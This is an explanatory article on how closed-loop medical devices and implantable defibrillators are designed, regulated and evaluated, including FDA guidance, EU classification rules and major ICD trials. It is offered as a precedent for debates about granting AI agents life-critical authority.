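# Closed-loop medical devices as a precedent for giving automated systems life-critical authority

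## How closed-loop devices work and what regulators ask of them

A closed-loop medical device senses a variable in a patient's body, computes a response, delivers it automatically and then senses again. No person approves the individual dose or shock. Automated insulin pumps work this way, as do implantable defibrillators, which detect dangerous heart rhythms and end them by pacing or shock. SEDASYS, a machine sold for sedating patients, worked in a similar way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether such a device may reach the market. In the European Union, notified bodies make that decision. These are organisations that member states designate to check devices against EU law.

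Regulators have given closed-loop medical devices life-critical authority since the 1980s. People debating how much freedom to allow AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, now cite these devices as a precedent. How good a precedent they are depends on engineering and legal details, starting with how the loop works.

### The control loop

A household thermostat is an everyday example of closed-loop control. Someone sets it to 20 °C, and the thermostat compares that setting with a thermometer's reading of the air. If the reading is too low, it switches the boiler on. As the room warms, the reading rises, and the thermostat switches the boiler off. If somebody opens a window, the thermometer registers the heat loss and the thermostat responds without being reprogrammed. Feedback can therefore handle disturbances that designers did not individually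 foresee, provided the thermometer is accurate and the boiler is powerful enough.

A closed-loop medical device has the same parts as a thermostat-controlled heating system, but it acts on a patient instead of a room. The FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), lists these parts as a sensor that measures a physiological variable, a control algorithm that turns readings into an action, and an actuator, such as a pump or a gas blender, that delivers it. In *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, Lenz attributes the new risks of these devices to the patient becoming part of the control system and to clinicians being less involved in responding to changes in the patient's condition.

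One of the FDA's examples is a ventilator that adjusts its own oxygen level. A clinician chooses a target for oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates the patient's actual saturation. The controller compares this estimate with the target, and the gas blender raises or lowers the oxygen concentration accordingly. The patient's lungs and blood respond, and the oximeter estimates the new saturation.

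The delay between a change in the oxygen supply and its effect on the blood makes these devices hard to tune. A very simple controller changes the oxygen at each step by K × (r − y), where r is the target saturation, y is the reading and K sets how strongly the controller reacts. If the target is 94 per cent, the reading is 90 and K is 0.5, the controller raises the oxygen in the mixture by two percentage points. If it recalculates every ten seconds and the blood takes a minute to show any effect, it makes six such increases, twelve points in all, before the first one registers. Saturation then climbs past the target, the controller cuts back just as late, and the patient swings between too much oxygen and too little. A smaller K reduces the swings but leaves the patient short of oxygen for longer.

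Real controllers are more elaborate, but their makers face the same trade-off. The FDA therefore asks them to specify how quickly the device responds, how far it overshoots, how long it takes to settle and how much error remains once it has. These terms come from IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for developing physiological closed-loop controllers. The FDA refers manufacturers to that standard, or to an equivalent method, at nearly every stage of design.

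Many sensors measure the quantity of interest only indirectly. In newborns, for example, continuous sampling of arterial blood may be impossible, so an automatic oxygen device has to rely on an oximeter's reading from the skin. Oximeters can lose accuracy at low saturations, where accuracy matters most. A nurse may question a wrong reading on a bedside monitor, but a closed-loop device turns it into a wrong dose. The FDA therefore warns that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may not be accurate enough to drive treatment.

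### Advising and acting

Two devices can run the same calculation but have different authority. An advisory device displays a low oxygen saturation reading and recommends more oxygen, and a nurse decides whether to turn the dial. A closed-loop device makes the adjustment itself, so no one has the chance to catch an error before it affects the patient. Protection has to come from the device's design or from someone who notices the error afterward.

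Devices differ in how much of the treatment they automate. A device may compute a dose and wait for a clinician to confirm it, adjust treatment continuously towards a target that a clinician chose, or choose the target as well. The FDA calls this the level of automation and ties it to how much the user takes part in a particular decision, so a single device can have different levels for different tasks. The agency asks makers to state which phases of therapy the automation controls (in anaesthesia, these are putting the patient under, keeping them under and bringing them round) and whether it also sets the therapeutic objective. Makers of insulin systems have increased automation in stages, automating background doses while users still announced their meals.

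The reasons for taking the person out of individual decisions are mainly time and attention. The FDA says automation can deliver treatment promptly when manual control would be too slow, keep dosing steadier, reduce overdoses and underdoses, and free caregivers from making small readjustments so they can attend to the rest of the patient's care. It also expects automation to create hazards that manual care does not have, and most of its 2023 guidance deals with those.

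### Routes to market, recalls and injury reports

The FDA sorts devices by risk, and the risk class determines the route to market. A maker using the 510(k) route shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, which normally means clinical trials. A fourth route, the humanitarian device exemption, covers devices for patients with rare conditions. Whatever the route, the permission covers an intended use, which specifies the purpose, patients and setting. The FDA can also require a post-approval study to see how the device performs in ordinary practice.

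The FDA's 2023 guidance covers all four routes and does not address classification. In the United States, then, closed-loop control does not by itself put a device on the hardest route.

Recalls also have classes, but they are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, with Class I the most serious. A Class I recall means there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers defects unlikely to hurt anyone. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the device where it is.

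Serious recalls are common among the devices that passed the toughest review. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, a news item from a society of regulatory professionals, describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* which found that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had a serious recall. The recalled devices shared no consistent characteristics, which the researchers took as a reason for closer surveillance after approval. Most high-risk therapeutic devices are not closed-loop, so the figure is limited evidence about automation, but it suggests that devices still need monitoring after they are approved.

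Surveillance after approval relies heavily on adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices, and the agency publishes the reports, which for years went into a database named MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for all the products it regulates, and scheduled it to replace MAUDE that May. The agency said its older databases were fragmented and had created blind spots. It also acknowledged that the reports have limitations, though clusters of them can point to an unnoticed risk. The new system changes where the reports go and who can search them, but it does not change manufacturers' reporting duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's commentary.

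The content of makers' reports is a bigger worry than the software. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, described a *BMJ* study of summary reporting, the practice of filing many incidents together. The FDA announced the end of its summary programme in 2019 but let the practice continue through exemptions it never made public. Of the summary reports in the study, 57 per cent described an event without identifying any device or use problem. Eleven per cent wrongly stated that they covered a single event, and nearly 12,000 events dropped out of the count. Nobody can work out a failure rate from such data. A sudden cluster of similar reports can still signal a problem, but a low total may only mean that makers filed badly.

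### Hazards in the patient, the device and the user

The FDA took eight years to develop its closed-loop guidance, from a public workshop on critical-care devices in October 2015 to a draft in December 2021 and the final text on 29 September 2023. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, noted that the final version contained more examples of devices and more risks for manufacturers to consider, and that manufacturers had asked for several of the changes. The examples include anaesthesia machines, ventilators, and systems that adjust blood-pressure drugs, deliver insulin or control body temperature.

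The FDA groups the causes of harm under three headings, and one of them, the patient, has no counterpart in most engineering. Two people given the same dose respond differently, and one person's response varies from day to day with disease progression, changes in sensitivity and the body clock. Meals, a change of position or another drug can all disturb the loop. The treatment may have effects that the sensor does not measure. An opioid that controls pain also slows breathing, and an anaesthetic lowers blood pressure. The agency asks makers to explain how clinicians currently make the decision and how the device's method differs. The agency's example is that good practice may call for a comprehensive assessment of the patient where the device will use one number.

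Loops can also interfere with each other. If a machine controls blood pressure with one drug and depth of anaesthesia with another, each drug also affects the variable that the other loop controls. The FDA wants makers to characterise this interaction before the two loops run together.

Device-related hazards are more familiar. Sensors drift, or pick up noise when the patient moves. Components stop communicating with each other. A pump delivers more or less than the controller ordered. A supplier changes a part, or a drug company changes a formulation, and the assembled system no longer meets its specification. Cybersecurity threats also count as device-related hazards. When a manufacturer uses a device already on the market as a component, the agency recommends first checking that device's recalls and injury reports, and asking whether a weakness that hardly matters in a stand-alone monitor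 matters once its readings control a pump.

Use-related hazards arise because the device changes the user's job. For example, a nurse who used to adjust the oxygen now watches a machine adjust it. The FDA acknowledges that users' behaviour in this new role is difficult to predict and that some errors may not appear until people use the device in a clinic or at home. It therefore asks makers who run clinical studies to record how users respond to faults, as well as how the device performs when it works normally.

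No maker can try every combination of patient, fault and disturbance on living people, so much of the evidence comes from simulation. A maker can model the whole system on a computer, including the patient, and run it through thousands of cases. It can also test the real hardware on a simulated patient, which exposes delays and mechanical limits that a purely virtual test may miss. The value of either test depends on how accurate the patient model is. Makers generally design the controller around a simple model of the body, and testing it only on that model is a weak test. The FDA expects them to evaluate it on a different model, typically a richer one, and to check a model's predictions against clinical or experimental data that were not used to build it.

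### Starting, stopping and staying within limits

A closed-loop device needs entrance criteria, the FDA's term for the information about the patient, the device and the surroundings that must be in place before automatic control starts. It also needs exit criteria for when automatic control ends, when the device has to give the user enough information about the patient and itself to manage safely. If a controller switches between modes, the screen should show which one is running and why it changed. Otherwise a clinician may act as if the previous mode were still running.

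A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. Switching off is often the wrong choice, because a patient who depends on a drug or on oxygen still needs it. In the agency's example, a drug-delivery device whose sensor comes loose can notify the user and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined rate, with the loop now open. The user then needs to see how much drug the patient has had, how the vital signs have changed, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they gave by hand in the meantime. Otherwise, the controller would calculate from an incomplete history and could breach its safety limits.

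Many fallback modes depend on somebody responding, so the FDA recommends that makers consider how long the user will take to react, whether that person can reach the necessary controls and what training they need. For example, if a patient comes to harm four minutes after the loop stops, and a nurse on a busy ward needs five to arrive, understand the screen and act, the fallback has failed even though every component worked. Where the instructions rely on a user to recognise an emerging danger and intervene, the agency says the maker should supply test results showing that this reliance is an adequate control. It also recommends that the fallback mode not get in the way of a user who wants to take over treatment.

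Other protections work without anyone's attention. The FDA suggests constraints that the controller cannot exceed, whatever it computes:

- a ceiling and a floor on what the device delivers at any moment, so that an anaesthesia machine, for example, never gives less than 21 per cent oxygen, roughly the level in ordinary air;
- a cap on the total over time, counting what the patient has received but the body has not yet responded to;
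- a limit on how fast delivery may change, which damps oscillation;
- a limit on how far the variable may overshoot or undershoot its target.

The cap on the total addresses the problem shown in the earlier oxygen calculation. A controller that tracks increases that have not yet taken full effect can delay further ones. For drugs, manufacturers can often take the limits from the approved labelling. These constraints deserve more credit than they usually get in discussions of oversight, because they still apply when the sensor is wrong, the algorithm is flawed and the nurse is in another room. They limit harm but do not prevent it, since a dose within the permitted range can still harm a patient if it is wrong for that moment.

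The agency recommends that devices log the system's variables, each change of mode, the number of automatic adjustments and clinician interventions, and whatever users entered. Investigators can then tell whether a faulty sensor, a bad algorithm or a misunderstood screen caused a problem, and manufacturers can use the same log in their injury reports.

Alarms alert the person who might still be able to act. The FDA wants warnings when a device nears its safe operating limits as well as when it breaks. Its example is delivery that stays at the maximum for longer than expected while the patient fails to reach the target. No component has failed in that case, but the device cannot increase delivery any further.

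### What automation does to the people watching it

The FDA defines four human-factors hazards, which call for different measures. A nurse looking after a patient on the self-adjusting ventilator could face any of these hazards.

Automation bias is the tendency to believe what an automated system reports without checking it. For example, a nurse may accept a reading of 94 per cent even though the sensor clip has slipped and the patient looks unwell. Complacency means checking less often and less carefully, as when a nurse who used to check a machine every ten minutes does so every hour because it has been right for weeks. A complacent nurse can still be sceptical of the reading when they do check.

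Loss of situational awareness means no longer having an accurate picture of the patient or the machine, because the machine has been making and carrying out the decisions. For example, a nurse may not know that the ventilator has doubled the oxygen since morning. Skill degradation is slower. After the device has done nearly all the adjusting for a few years, the nurse is worse at doing it by hand.

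These hazards are most likely to cause harm together when the device switches to a fallback mode. Something has gone wrong, and the device returns control to a person who has been watching less closely, has lost track of the treatment and is out of practice. The FDA gives no figures for how often any of this happens. It mostly recommends better design and practice. It suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias and loss of awareness in practice sessions, along with failed alarms and rare emergencies, so that they don't first encounter a failing closed-loop system while treating a patient.

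The FDA warns in its guidance that a patient can deteriorate unnoticed even when a closed-loop device is working perfectly, because the device can remove the alarms and manual dose changes that would otherwise have alerted the user. Suppose the patient's lungs are getting worse. Without automation, oxygen saturation would fall, an alarm would sound and somebody would come. With it, the controller gives more oxygen after each small drop, so saturation stays at 94 per cent and no alarm sounds. The only sign of trouble is the rising amount of oxygen. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display how much treatment it is giving and has given, with alarms where necessary.

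This problem is different from a malfunction and harder to test for. Every performance measure for the controller looks good until the actuator reaches its limit, and by then the patient may have little reserve left. An observer therefore has to monitor how hard the actuator is working as well as the result.

### Where the American guidance stops

The guidance is not legally binding. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance documents means a recommendation, and that makers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Makers' binding duties come from statute and regulation. For example, they must run a documented design process under the agency's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. A company that ignores the advice on fallback modes breaks no rule, but it still has to persuade a reviewer that its device is safe.

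The FDA says that parts of the guidance may apply to implants such as pacemakers and nerve stimulators, but that these devices may raise further considerations, such as the long-term effects of closed-loop control, which the guidance does not address. An implant may run for years in someone who is driving, sleeping or abroad, while a ventilator patient is in a hospital bed with staff nearby. The guidance also makes no specific recommendations on clinical studies, because the FDA considers the devices and their risks too varied.

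For a comparison with AI, the most important gap in the FDA's guidance is machine learning. The guidance discusses controllers that engineers derive from a mathematical model of the body and controllers that follow a table of rules from clinical practice, both of which give a reviewer something to inspect. Even with a rule table, a trial that tested hourly dose changes doesn't fully support a device that changes doses more often. For a controller trained on data, the FDA asks makers to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to show that the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. The agency says it has no further specific recommendations on machine learning and invites makers to discuss their design and test plans with it.

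Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising its guidance on AI-enabled devices, in draft since January 2025, and drafting guidance on generative AI.

### The European rule

European law classifies closed-loop devices more bluntly. Annex VIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest risk. Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device", and gives closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. A notified body examines the technical file of every class III device, but for most class IIa and IIb devices it examines only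 the files of a representative sample.

The rule's effect is easiest to see by comparing how closed-loop devices and similar equipment without a loop are regulated. The examples below come from the regulation and from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2021-24* (2021), non-binding advice from a committee of national authorities.

| Device | Rule | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment | 11 | IIa; IIb or III if the decision could cause grave harm |
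| Feeding pump | 12 | IIa |
| Infusion pump, ventilator or anaesthesia machine | 12 | IIb |
| Infusion pump with built-in sensors that adapt the infusion | 22 | III |
| Automated closed-loop insulin system | 22 | III |
| Automated or semi-automatic external defibrillator | 22 | III |

European law puts closed-loop devices in class III, the highest class. Adding a sensor and a controller to an infusion pump therefore moves it up a class, even though it delivers the same drug into the same vein. The class of advisory software depends on the harm that a decision based on it could cause. It reaches class III only when that harm could be death or irreversible decline, as with software that reads images to guide treatment for acute stroke.

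The semi-automatic defibrillator is hard to classify as either advising or acting. It analyses the heart rhythm and prompts a bystander to press the shock button, so a person formally approves the shock. The Medical Device Coordination Group still puts it in class III. That seems right, because a bystander who cannot read a heart rhythm contributes very little judgement, and Rule 22 depends on how far the device's diagnosis determines the treatment, regardless of who presses the button.

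Implants reach class III by another path, since Rule 8 places all active implantable devices there whether or not they contain a loop.

The European Commission proposed a broad simplification of the device rules in December 2025. Its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would rewrite Rule 11 so that software's class depends on how serious the patient's situation is and on whether the output informs or drives clinical management. Rule 22 would not change. The proposal was still before the legislators in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Medical devices* (2026).

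## Implantable defibrillators and shocks no one approves in the moment

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered generator that usually sits under the skin of the chest, with one or more leads running to the heart. The leads carry the heart's electrical signal to the generator and pacing pulses or a shock back. The device treats two rhythms that arise in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too fast, sometimes so fast that they barely fill with blood between beats. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump no blood, and the person collapses within seconds.

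### From a dog in Baltimore to FDA approval

Michel Mirowski, a cardiologist, had the idea for an implantable defibrillator after Harry Heller, his superior at a hospital in Israel, began having bouts of ventricular tachycardia in 1966 and soon died. Mirowski later moved to Sinai Hospital in Baltimore, where he and a junior colleague, Morton Mower, started work on the device in July 1969. A month later they tested a crude prototype, made from a broken defibrillator paddle, on a dog. Journals rejected their paper before one accepted it. A pacemaker company began funding them in 1970 but pulled out two years later because it saw no market, according to *The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a history in the *BC Medical Journal*.

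*Implanted standby defibrillators* (Lown and Axelrod, 1972), published in *Circulation*, gave the sceptics' view. Bernard Lown, a leading authority on defibrillation, held that the very rare patient with frequent bouts of fibrillation belonged in a coronary care unit and would do better on effective anti-arrhythmic treatment (reproduced in *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8*). Other critics accused Mirowski of trying to build "a bomb inside the body", according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *First Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator (ICD)*.

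About two-thirds of people who die suddenly do so outside hospital, where a coronary care unit cannot help them, according to an estimate cited in *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation* (King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues, 1985). Mirowski found a new partner in Stephen Heilman, a physician and engineer with a small equipment company, and in 1975 their film of an implanted device reviving a dog changed many minds. On 4 February 1980, the surgeon Levi Watkins implanted the first device in a person, a 57-year-old woman at Johns Hopkins Hospital who had fibrillated repeatedly after a heart attack. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) describes how she later fibrillated again and the device stopped it.

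By May 1984 more than 300 people had the device. Investigators at first required patients to have survived at least two cardiac arrests, and later only one. The survival evidence had no control group. Watkins and his colleagues reported in 1983 on 65 survivors of cardiac arrest, 37 of whom received the device without other heart surgery. One-year survival in those 37 was 75 per cent, against a hypothetical 45 per cent for the same patients without it. This comparison is weak evidence because it depends on a guess about how many of the treated episodes would have been fatal. Doctors could, however, watch the device work. At the Cleveland Clinic, King-Rankine and colleagues deliberately induced a lethal rhythm in their patient during the operation and waited. The device took 13 seconds to recognise the rhythm and charge, then delivered 27 joules, and the heart recovered.

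The FDA received the application for premarket approval of the implantable defibrillator on 26 September 1983 and approved it on 4 October 1985, according to Beudamed's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (Non-Crt)*, a copy of the agency's record. The intended use was limited to people who had survived a cardiac arrest outside an acute heart attack, and people with recurrent arrhythmias that doctors could still provoke in the laboratory despite drugs. All of them needed a full cardiological work-up first. These patients had a high chance of dying without the device, which is the best justification for giving an unproven automatic system this authority on such thin data.

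Randomised trials in similar patients followed in the 1990s. Leong and colleagues report that, in pooled results from three of them, defibrillators reduced deaths by 28 per cent compared with drug treatment, mostly because fewer people died of arrhythmias.

The FDA approved more capable defibrillators, and their use in more patients, in stages. The original model recognised only fibrillation, and nobody could reprogram it. In the early 1990s the agency approved a Medtronic device that The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter, described as the first third-generation defibrillator on the US market. Third-generation devices could pace the heart as well as shock it. In 1996 the FDA extended its approval of one maker's device to another group of heart attack patients, six days after receiving the application.

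### One decision, step by step

Suppose a clinician has programmed an ICD with two rate zones, one for tachycardia from 190 to 230 beats a minute and one for fibrillation above that. The patient is washing up when the ventricles start beating 200 times a minute. The device measures the gap between beats, now 300 milliseconds, which puts the rhythm in the tachycardia zone.

The device then checks how long the fast rhythm lasts, because many arrhythmias stop by themselves. It counts how many of the recent gaps between beats are short enough to qualify. A common setting requires 30 of the last 40, which takes at least nine seconds at 200 beats a minute. An older setting requires 18 of the last 24, which takes a little over five seconds at the same rate.

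Exercise, fright or an arrhythmia in the atria, the heart's upper chambers, can make the ventricles beat as fast as an arrhythmia that starts in the ventricles themselves. Doctors call these supraventricular rhythms, and a shock for one of them is an inappropriate shock. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) describes the tests, called discriminators, that controllers use to distinguish these rhythms from ventricular ones.

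| Discriminator | Reasoning | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Ventricular tachycardia starts abruptly; exercise raises the rate gradually | Exercise can itself trigger ventricular tachycardia |
| Stability | Ventricular tachycardia is regular; atrial fibrillation reaches the ventricles irregularly | Fast atrial fibrillation can look regular |
| Waveform | A beat that starts in the ventricles has a different electrical shape from a stored normal beat | A loose match setting can make a true tachycardia pass as normal |
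| Atrial comparison | If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, the problem is in the ventricles | Many devices have no atrial lead, and adding one has not clearly reduced inappropriate shocks |

Medtronic's waveform test scores each beat against a stored template, and a beat usually counts as a match if it scores at least 70 per cent. The device withholds treatment if three or more of the last eight beats match. Any setting that spares more patients an inappropriate shock also raises the chance of withholding a necessary one, so many devices skip discriminators like this one in the fibrillation zone, where a missed arrhythmia would be fatal.

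If the rhythm still counts as ventricular tachycardia, the device usually tries antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small pulses at a rate slightly faster than the tachycardia. The burst can break the circuit that sustains the rhythm, and the patient may feel little or nothing. If pacing fails, or if the rhythm was already in the fibrillation zone, the device charges a capacitor from its battery, delivers a shock, and senses the rhythm again. The 1980s model gave a first shock of about 25 joules and, if the arrhythmia continued, up to three more at 30 joules. It needed 35 seconds of normal rhythm before it could start a new set of shocks.

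That model had a much simpler controller. It checked the heart rate and the proportion of time the signal spent near its baseline, which is high in a normal rhythm and close to zero in fibrillation. It acted only when both measures indicated fibrillation. The whole sequence took 10 to 30 seconds.

### Why nobody is asked first

In experiments on dogs in the 1930s, researchers could stop fibrillation with an electric current, but if they waited more than two minutes, the oxygen-starved heart would not resume beating, according to Invention & Technology's *A Shock To The System*. A doctor asked to approve an implanted defibrillator's shocks would have to be reachable at any hour for years, and would have to read the heart trace and answer within a fraction of those two minutes.

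The patient is no better placed to approve the shock, because someone in fibrillation is unconscious or about to be. A device that waited for a yes would fail the people who most need it. A veto avoids this problem, because the device treats a patient who doesn't answer. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) proposed an ICD that would sound an alarm on the patient's phone or watch and treat unless the patient pressed a button. Pressing it would also provide information that heart rate alone does not, since a patient who responds probably still has blood reaching the brain. The alarm would repeat every ten seconds in the first minute and less often after that. Above a set heart rate, the device would treat even if the patient pressed the button.

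The phone app for cancelling shocks was hypothetical when Noordman and colleagues wrote about it, but they list most of its drawbacks. The phone has to be within reach, the alarm may go off while the patient is driving, some people would be frightened by the responsibility, and a bystander or an intruder could cancel a shock that the patient needed. Wearable defibrillators, which patients use for short periods, already let the wearer abort a shock by pressing two buttons at once.

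Without a veto over individual shocks, people control an ICD mainly in advance. A doctor decides who gets one, and a clinician sets the rates, durations and discriminators. The large trials of the following decades tested both choices.

### MADIT-II and SCD-HeFT

By the late 1990s, the open question was whether to implant ICDs in people who were at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia but had never had one. Doctors estimate that risk largely from the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, which is above half in a healthy heart.

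Moss, Zareba and colleagues (2002) reported the MADIT-II trial in *Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction*. They recruited 1,232 patients at 76 hospitals. Each patient had had a heart attack at least a month earlier and had an ejection fraction of 30 per cent or less. They randomly assigned 742 to receive an implantable defibrillator and 490 to conventional drug treatment. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2 per cent of the defibrillator group died, compared with 19.8 per cent of the conventional treatment group, or roughly one death avoided for every 18 devices. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death at any moment, was 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.93). The investigators checked the data weekly against preset stopping boundaries and halted the trial in November 2001, when the results crossed the boundary for benefit.

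The survival curves did not separate until about nine months after enrolment. But 19.9 per cent of the ICD group were hospitalised with heart failure, against 14.9 per cent of the others, a difference that could have been chance. Moss and colleagues suggested that patients saved from sudden death by the device lived long enough for their hearts to fail, but also considered that the shocks might do damage.

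The SCD-HeFT trial addressed a similar question for heart failure in general, and also tested a drug. *Amiodarone or an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator for congestive heart failure* (Bardy, Lee and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 2,521 patients with ejection fractions of 35 per cent or less. All received standard treatment and were randomly assigned to a placebo (847 patients), the anti-arrhythmic drug amiodarone (845) or an ICD (829). After a median of nearly four years, 29 per cent of the placebo group, 28 per cent of the amiodarone group and 22 per cent of the ICD group had died. The ICD cut the risk of death by 23 per cent relative to placebo, an absolute reduction of 7.2 percentage points at five years, while amiodarone made no difference.

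The ICDs in SCD-HeFT could only deliver shocks, and the investigators programmed them conservatively. So a fairly simple controller, set to act rarely, was enough to save lives in this population.

In 2002 the FDA extended the approved use of Guidant's ICDs, the devices tested in MADIT-II, to people at high risk of a first arrhythmia, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness*. But ICDs do not benefit everyone with a weak heart. Leong and colleagues describe two trials, DINAMIT and IRIS, in which ICDs implanted within about six weeks of a heart attack did not improve survival. In DANISH, a 2016 trial of 1,116 patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, ICDs reduced arrhythmic deaths by about three percentage points but did not significantly reduce deaths overall. These patients had better drugs than participants in earlier trials, and many died of causes a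 shock could not treat. An ICD can work correctly and still do little for the patient, so the choice of which patients to approve it for matters as much as the algorithm.

### Shocks for the wrong rhythm

According to Fleeman and Aleong, between 13 and 17 per cent of patients received an inappropriate shock in the era of the MADIT-II and SCD-HeFT trials. In a later pooled analysis of 16 trials, the rate was 6.4 per cent of patients a year and fell over time.

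Atrial fibrillation is the most common cause of inappropriate shocks, followed by other supraventricular rhythms and then sensing errors. Sensing errors occur when a broken lead generates electrical noise that the device counts as heartbeats, when nearby equipment interferes, or when the device counts one beat twice because it also picks up the heart's recovery wave. In one analysis of 1,570 inappropriate shocks, noise and other sensing errors accounted for only 8.5 per cent. In most of the rest, the device had presumably measured the ventricular rate correctly but misidentified its origin, so a more accurate sensor would not have prevented the shock.

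A shock is painful for a conscious person. The Cleveland patient felt as if something had suddenly struck him in the chest. A shock can also lead to further medical procedures. In an analysis of more than 10,000 patients, about half of those who had an inappropriate shock went on to have coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

Inappropriate shocks are also associated with a higher risk of death. In one cohort, a single inappropriate shock was associated with 1.6 times the risk, and five with 3.7 times. The shocks themselves may contribute to these deaths, but sicker hearts also produce more of the rhythms that trigger shocks. A study of 1,411 patients partly separated the two explanations. Multiple shocks for atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse prognosis, while shocks from a failed lead, which have little to do with the heart's condition,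 were not. Correct treatment is also associated with a higher risk of death. In SCD-HeFT, patients whose ICD had treated a real ventricular arrhythmia had more than five times the risk of those whose device had not, according to *Predictors and Prognostic Significance of Appropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy*. The observational evidence mostly suggests that shocks are a marker of disease, although it cannot rule out some direct harm.

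A shock is classed as "appropriate" if a ventricular arrhythmia met the programmed criteria, even if the patient was not in danger. Noordman and colleagues cite findings that about 35 per cent of ventricular tachycardia episodes end by themselves, and an estimate that fewer than a third of ICD treatments save a life. They call the other treatments unnecessary therapy.

### MADIT-RIT: making the device slower to act

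Doctors used to program ICDs to respond quickly and at fairly low heart rates. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they knew this caused more inappropriate shocks, but thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent deterioration and sudden death. To test that belief in MADIT-RIT, Moss and a new group of investigators randomised 1,500 patients with no history of sustained ventricular arrhythmia to one of three programmes and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The last two columns give hazard ratios relative to conventional programming.

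| Programme | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 and above | First inappropriate therapy | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | After 1 second | After 1 second | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | Record only | After 2.5 seconds | After 2.5 seconds | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 2.5 seconds | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Both cautious programmes cut the risk of inappropriate therapy (pacing or a shock) by more than three-quarters. Deaths fell by about half with high-rate programming (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). They also fell with delayed programming, but that reduction could have been chance (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.02). Fainting, the obvious risk of waiting, did not increase significantly.

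Appropriate therapy fell as well, which suggests that many of the slower tachycardias would have stopped without help. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), pointed this out and called the mortality result "hypothesis generating". It also raised the possibility that antitachycardia pacing, which doctors had regarded as the gentle option, is itself harmful. Pacing can turn a tolerable tachycardia into a faster one or into fibrillation. A later analysis of the trial by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, still described the cause of the fall in deaths as incompletely evaluated.

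The finding on inappropriate therapy is much firmer than the one on deaths. In another trial, ADVANCE III, the longer 30-out-of-40 count reduced inappropriate shocks compared with the 18-out-of-24 count, without causing more fainting.

In an editorial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic drew a general rule from the MADIT-RIT trial, advising "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias, according to Stuart in *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

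MADIT-RIT appeared 27 years after the first ICD was approved. For much of that time, many patients had devices that treated them too soon, and their doctors had no easy way to tell. When an ICD treats a tachycardia that was about to stop anyway, the stored record shows an arrhythmia, a treatment and a recovery, which looks like a success. The excess treatment became clear only when MADIT-RIT randomly assigned patients to different device settings and compared the results.

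### Programming and shock rates today

The trial's lesson became part of international advice. For patients without a previous arrhythmia, the Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement on Optimal Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming and Testing* (2015) recommends setting the lowest heart rate that triggers treatment between 185 and 200 beats a minute, and having the device wait at least 6 to 12 seconds or 30 intervals before treating. The society updated the manufacturer-specific settings in 2019, reaffirmed the document in 2020 and scheduled a formal reassessment by October 2025.

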